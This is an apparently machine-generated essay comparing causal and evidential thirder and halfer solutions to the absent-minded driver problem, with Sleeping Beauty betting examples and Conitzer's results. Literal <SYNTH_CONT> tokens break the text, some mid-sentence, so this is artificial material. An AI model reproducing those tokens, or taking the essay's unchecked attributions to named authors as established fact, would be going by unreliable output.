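Armstrong's driver settles on p = 2/3 without using a credence about where he is. Drivers who do use one can also reach 2/3, provided the credence suits their decision theory. The credence can be thirder or halfer. A causal theorist holds fixed what he does at the other intersection, while an evidential theorist assumes it changes with his choice here. With the usual payoffs of 0, 4 and 1, two of the four combinations give 2/3, one gives a lower p and one gives a higher p.

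### The causal thirder

Aumann and colleagues combine the thirder credence with causal reasoning. Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability q at any intersection, so his credence in being at the first is 1/(1 + q). At the first, exiting is worth 0 and continuing is worth 4 − 3q, since he will exit or continue at the second as expected. At the second, continuing costs him 3. His overall gain from continuing rather than exiting is

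[(4 − 3q) − 3q]/(1 + q) = (4 − 6q)/(1 + q).

He should continue for certain if q is below 2/3 and exit for certain if it is above 2/3, but either choice would contradict his expectation. His choice can match his expectation only at q = 2/3, where continuing gains 2 with credence 3/5 and loses 3 with credence 2/5, so he is indifferent between continuing and exiting.

This matches the planning optimum because the expression 4 − 6q is the slope of the planning formula. Raising p slightly at both intersections changes the expected payoff by the effect at the first plus q times the effect at the second, since q is the probability of reaching the second. The thirder's credences are in the same ratio, 1 to q, so he weighs the two effects as the planner does. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best plan always passes this test. Board constructs an exception in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*,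 but only by dropping the usual assumption that the places a driver can confuse form separate groups.

Schwarz is dissatisfied with this solution. A driver who knows that q is 2/3 expects 8/5 whatever he does here, so he has no reason to choose the 2/3 coin over any other, and it is hard to see how he could be sure of choosing it. Yudkowsky points out that causal theorists have proposed the same solution to Death in Damascus, a puzzle about a man who expects Death to be waiting in whichever city he chooses. In both cases, the solution is to look for a policy under which every option seems equally good. It also requires a coin, because without one the driver goes back to changing his mind endlessly.

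Schwarz is also wrong to object that no p would be stable if the first exit also led to a motel, making the payoffs 1, 4 and 1. The gain from continuing would be proportional to 3 − 6q, which is zero at q = 1/2, the planning optimum for those payoffs.

### The evidential halfer

Schwarz's own solution is to use the halfer credence, which divides each trip's probability among the intersections on that trip. If a halfer assumes that he will use the same p at both intersections, a trip's payoff does not depend on which of its intersections he is at. The division therefore does not affect his expected payoff, which is 4p − 3p². He agrees with the planner about the value of every p, including the 5/4 he can expect from using a fair coin, a value that the causal thirder's test does not provide.

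The halfer's solution requires an odd belief about the coin. Suppose he has chosen p = 2/3 and then learns that he is at the first intersection. As Schwarz shows, his credence that he will continue is now p/(2 − p), or 1/2, although he is about to toss a coin that favours continuing by 2 to 1. The thirder would use the coin's odds. The halfer cannot do the same and keep his solution, because with the ordinary odds at the first intersection his expected payoff would become (4p − 3p²)(3 − p)/2, which is highest at about p = 0.58 rather than 2/3.

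### The case for 0.53

An evidential thirder maximises (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), the expression Armstrong first reached in 2009 and then corrected. The maximum is at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. Schwarz takes this result as a sign that something has gone wrong, but Milano and Perea defend it.

Milano and Perea divide the trip into two periods, which gives six possibilities, one for each of the three destinations in each period. The driver starts by treating the two periods as equally likely within each trip. When he sees an intersection, he can rule out being in the second period of a trip to the disastrous area, because he would already have left the highway. Ordinary Bayesian updating on the other five possibilities gives the thirder's credence of 1/(1 + p) in being at the first intersection. They conclude that he does learn something on the road, so he has a reason to change his plan.

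They also prove a theorem about bets on whether the trip will end safely, at home or at the motel. Someone offers the driver one bet in the bar and another at every intersection. He avoids a guaranteed loss on every such pair of bets if and only if his odds on a safe ending double when he sees an intersection.

The theorem supports the thirder credence, but it gives no reason to prefer 0.53 to 2/3. A thirder who continues with probability 2/3 has odds of 2 to 1 on a safe ending in the bar and 4 to 1 on the road, so he passes as well. Milano and Perea also assume that the driver values each roadside bet separately, since he has no immediate control over the bet at the other intersection. Yet when he chooses p, he assumes he will choose the same p there.

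If he treated bets as he treats turns, he could accept a set of bets that is certain to lose him money. Suppose the bar bet costs him 2.5 cents if he ends up safe and pays 3 cents if he does not. Each roadside bet pays 1 cent if he ends up safe and costs 4 cents if he does not. This example is not Milano and Perea's. With p at 0.53, he expects to gain from the bar bet, and also from the roadside bet if he counts it twice on safe trips. But if he accepts them all, he loses half a cent on a safe trip and one cent on any other.

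Continuing with probability 0.53 has an expected payoff of about 1.28 under the planning formula, so the driver gives up nearly 0.06 per trip. Schwarz notes that someone could charge such a driver for switching coins. In the bar he would pay up to 0.058 to exchange a 0.53 coin for a 2/3 coin, and on the road he would pay up to 0.07 in total to change back. Milano and Perea accept that he should choose 2/3 if he has to fix his choice in advance. They deny that he can rationally commit to it when he will be free to choose later, because his later self will be just as rational and will have updated correctly.

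A small change to the road casts doubt on their answer. Suppose the exit to the disastrous area leads past another junction that looks like the first two, where either turning leaves the payoff at 0. The driver now meets two junctions that he cannot tell apart on every trip, so he has nothing to rule out. An evidential thirder's expected payoff becomes 4p − 3p², and his best p moves from 0.53 to 2/3. It is hard to see why a junction that cannot affect any payoff should change what he does at the others.

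### The causal halfer, and all four together

A causal halfer who expects to continue with probability q gives credence 1 − q/2 to being at the first intersection. If he uses the coin's ordinary odds, his gain from continuing is

(1 − q/2)(4 − 3q) − 3q/2 = 4 − 6.5q + 1.5q²,

which is zero at (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.74. He gives the second intersection less weight than the planner does, so he continues too often. The loss is small, since this p is worth about 1.32 before the trip.

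Schwarz finds the same dividing point but does not offer it as a solution. With Schwarz's adjusted odds for the coin, a driver who expects to continue with probability 0.74 would rather exit for certain or continue for certain than toss any coin, so the driver's reasoning never settles. To avoid this, Schwarz suggests that the driver should not hold q fixed, even under CDT, because q is his choice at any intersection, including this one. That would bring a causal halfer back to 2/3 but move a causal thirder from 2/3 to 0.53.

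In the table, the causal halfer uses the coin's ordinary odds. Schwarz gives the first three values on the road. The formulas above give the fourth, as well as the values before the trip in the last two rows.

| Credence | Other turn | p | Value on the road | Value before the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | Held fixed | 2/3 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Halfer | Changes with this one | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
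| Thirder | Changes with this one | 0.53 | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| Halfer | Held fixed | 0.74 | 1.49 | 1.32 |

The first two rows support Armstrong's remark that an evidential halfer generally decides as a causal thirder does. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) explains why. A thirder multiplies a world's probability by the number of wakings in it, and an evidential theorist multiplies the effect of her choice by that number. An evidential thirder does both and so counts the wakings twice, while a causal halfer does neither and ignores the repetition. Conitzer reports a proof by R. A. Briggs that both the causal thirder and the evidential halfer are safe from bets that guarantee a loss, as long as Beauty has the same information at every waking.

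### Where they part

The causal thirder and the evidential halfer can still choose differently in the driver's problem. Take an invented version in which exiting at the first intersection pays 2, exiting at the second pays 0 and driving straight through pays 3. The planning formula is

2(1 − p) + 3p² = 2 − 2p + 3p²,

so always continuing is best, with a payoff of 3. An evidential halfer uses the same formula and chooses p = 1.

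A causal thirder who expects always to exit is certain that he is at the first intersection. If he continued, he would expect to exit at the second and get 0, so he exits and gets 2. His expectation is correct, and he has no reason to change. Always continuing is also stable, and so is continuing with probability p = 1/3, where he is indifferent. But p = 1/3 is the worst plan, with an expected payoff of 5/3. The causal thirder's test finds points where the planning curve is flat or where it rises toward an end of the range, and these need not be its highest point.

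For cases with several stable choices, Aumann and colleagues reply that the driver can coordinate with himself only before he sets out, when he will naturally pick the best plan. They write in *The Forgetful Passenger* that the decision that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal when he acts, so he has no reason to abandon it on the road. This argument works for a driver who made a plan in the bar and remembers it, but it does not help one who never made a plan or who has somehow settled into always exiting. Armstrong's rule does not depend on an earlier plan.

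Evidential reasoners have their own difficulty when their information varies. In Conitzer's example, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin gives grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if that coin gives the opposite colour.

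In a white room, halfers and thirders agree that the second coin gave "opposite" with probability 2/3. A causal reasoner expects the new bet to return 22, so she refuses to pay 24. An evidential reasoner thinks that if she accepts here, she would also accept in a black room. She therefore expects to gain 18 with probability 2/3 and lose 24 with probability 1/3, an average gain of 4, so she accepts. The first bet also looked favourable, so she accepts every bet offered and loses 2 however the coins land.

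Her mistake is to apply her choice to the black room while ignoring one of the outcomes in which she would wake there. Being in a white room rules out a black Monday followed by a grey Tuesday, an outcome in which accepting would lose money. An agent following Armstrong's rule would keep the ordinary probability of 1/2 for each result of the second coin, see that always accepting the later bet loses 3 on average, and refuse it.

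### When causal reasoning is enough

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, identifies a class of problems, which he calls additive, in which a causal thirder always does as well as the best plan. In an additive problem, Beauty's actions don't affect how often she wakes or what she later knows, and the effect of each action on her total payoff doesn't depend on her other actions. The coupon problem is additive, but the driver's problem fails both conditions, so the driver can get stuck on a bad plan.

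Causal halfers have no such guarantee. Piccione and Rubinstein's bet of $1.10 against $1 is additive, and a causal halfer who accepts it at every waking loses money on average.

Conitzer does not think this settles the dispute about credence, because causal reasoners can also lose when nobody disputes the probabilities. In his Three Awakenings game, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times. If she assumes that her other two presses match each other, pressing Right now gets her $100 more than pressing Left, whichever button the other two are. So she always presses Right and ends up with $100, when always pressing Left would have given her $200.

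Randomising would help her here, as it helps the driver. If she pressed Right with a probability of about 0.15 each time, she would average about $221, and a causal reasoner who expected to do so would have no reason to change. (Conitzer does not calculate this.)

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether a causal theorist can always reach the best plan by adopting suitable beliefs about where she is. They begin with Newcomb's problem, in which one box holds $1,000 and the other holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the first. A causal theorist normally takes both. But if she gives credence 1/2 to being a simulation that the predictor is running, taking only the second box has an expected advantage of $499,500, because a simulated choice to leave the first box causes the predictor to fill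 the second.

They then consider agents whose behaviour depends less exactly on another agent's. In one example, a woman thinks that her twin, who must choose twice, imitates her imperfectly. She can model each of the twin's choices as running three simulations of her and following the majority five times in six. She then gives credence 1/7 to being herself and 6/7 to being one of the six simulations.

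Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if the other agents' probabilities vary smoothly (differentiably) with hers, she can form beliefs under which CDT permits the best plan. If the probabilities are only continuous, she can approach the best plan through a series of ever closer simulation models. If they are discontinuous, in some cases no reasonable beliefs make CDT permit the best plan. The results also require the agents' actions at different times to be independent random draws once their policies are fixed, like the driver's separate tosses.

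The driver's case is the simplest kind of smooth dependence, since p is the same at both intersections, and the ordinary thirder credence is enough. The theorems guarantee only that CDT permits the best plan. With payoffs of 2, 0 and 3, CDT also permits always exiting.

### Do location probabilities mean anything?

If the driver can choose well without a credence about where he is, or with either of two credences and a matching decision theory, it is unclear what the credence is for. In 2017, Armstrong argued that probability is "the wrong tool" for such problems. Long-run frequencies do not fix Sleeping Beauty's credence, because one can count either the wakings at which she guesses correctly or the experiments in which she does. Bets do not fix it either, because which bets she accepts also depends on her values. He adds that one could restate his theory with various probability assignments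 and update each in the usual way, so none of them is fundamental.

One can accept his rule and still reject this conclusion. Suppose the driver continues with probability 2/3 at each intersection, and after each choice he sees a sign naming the intersection he has just left. Over many trips, three-fifths of the signs he reads will name the first. The thirder's 3/5 describes what the driver should expect to see, even though he did not need that number to choose and the sign comes too late to help him.

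Armstrong could answer that this only favours counting by intersections. If someone picked one intersection at random from each trip, two-thirds of those picked would be the first, as the halfer says. Both frequencies are real, so the dispute is about which one the driver means when he asks where he is now. The thirder's reading is more natural, because the driver reads every sign and nobody picks one intersection from each trip.

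Earning more does not show that a credence is correct. Conitzer adds a coin to the Three Awakenings game. With probability 99% the original rules apply, and with probability 1% Beauty gets $100 each time she presses Left. If she believes the correct odds, she always presses Right and averages $99. If she mistakenly reverses them, she always presses Left and averages $201.

Conitzer also describes a Beauty who cares only about the next few moments. She knows she will wake on both Monday and Tuesday but get chocolate only on Tuesday. She has no decision to make, but when she wakes she hopes it is Tuesday, and she can sensibly ask how likely that is.
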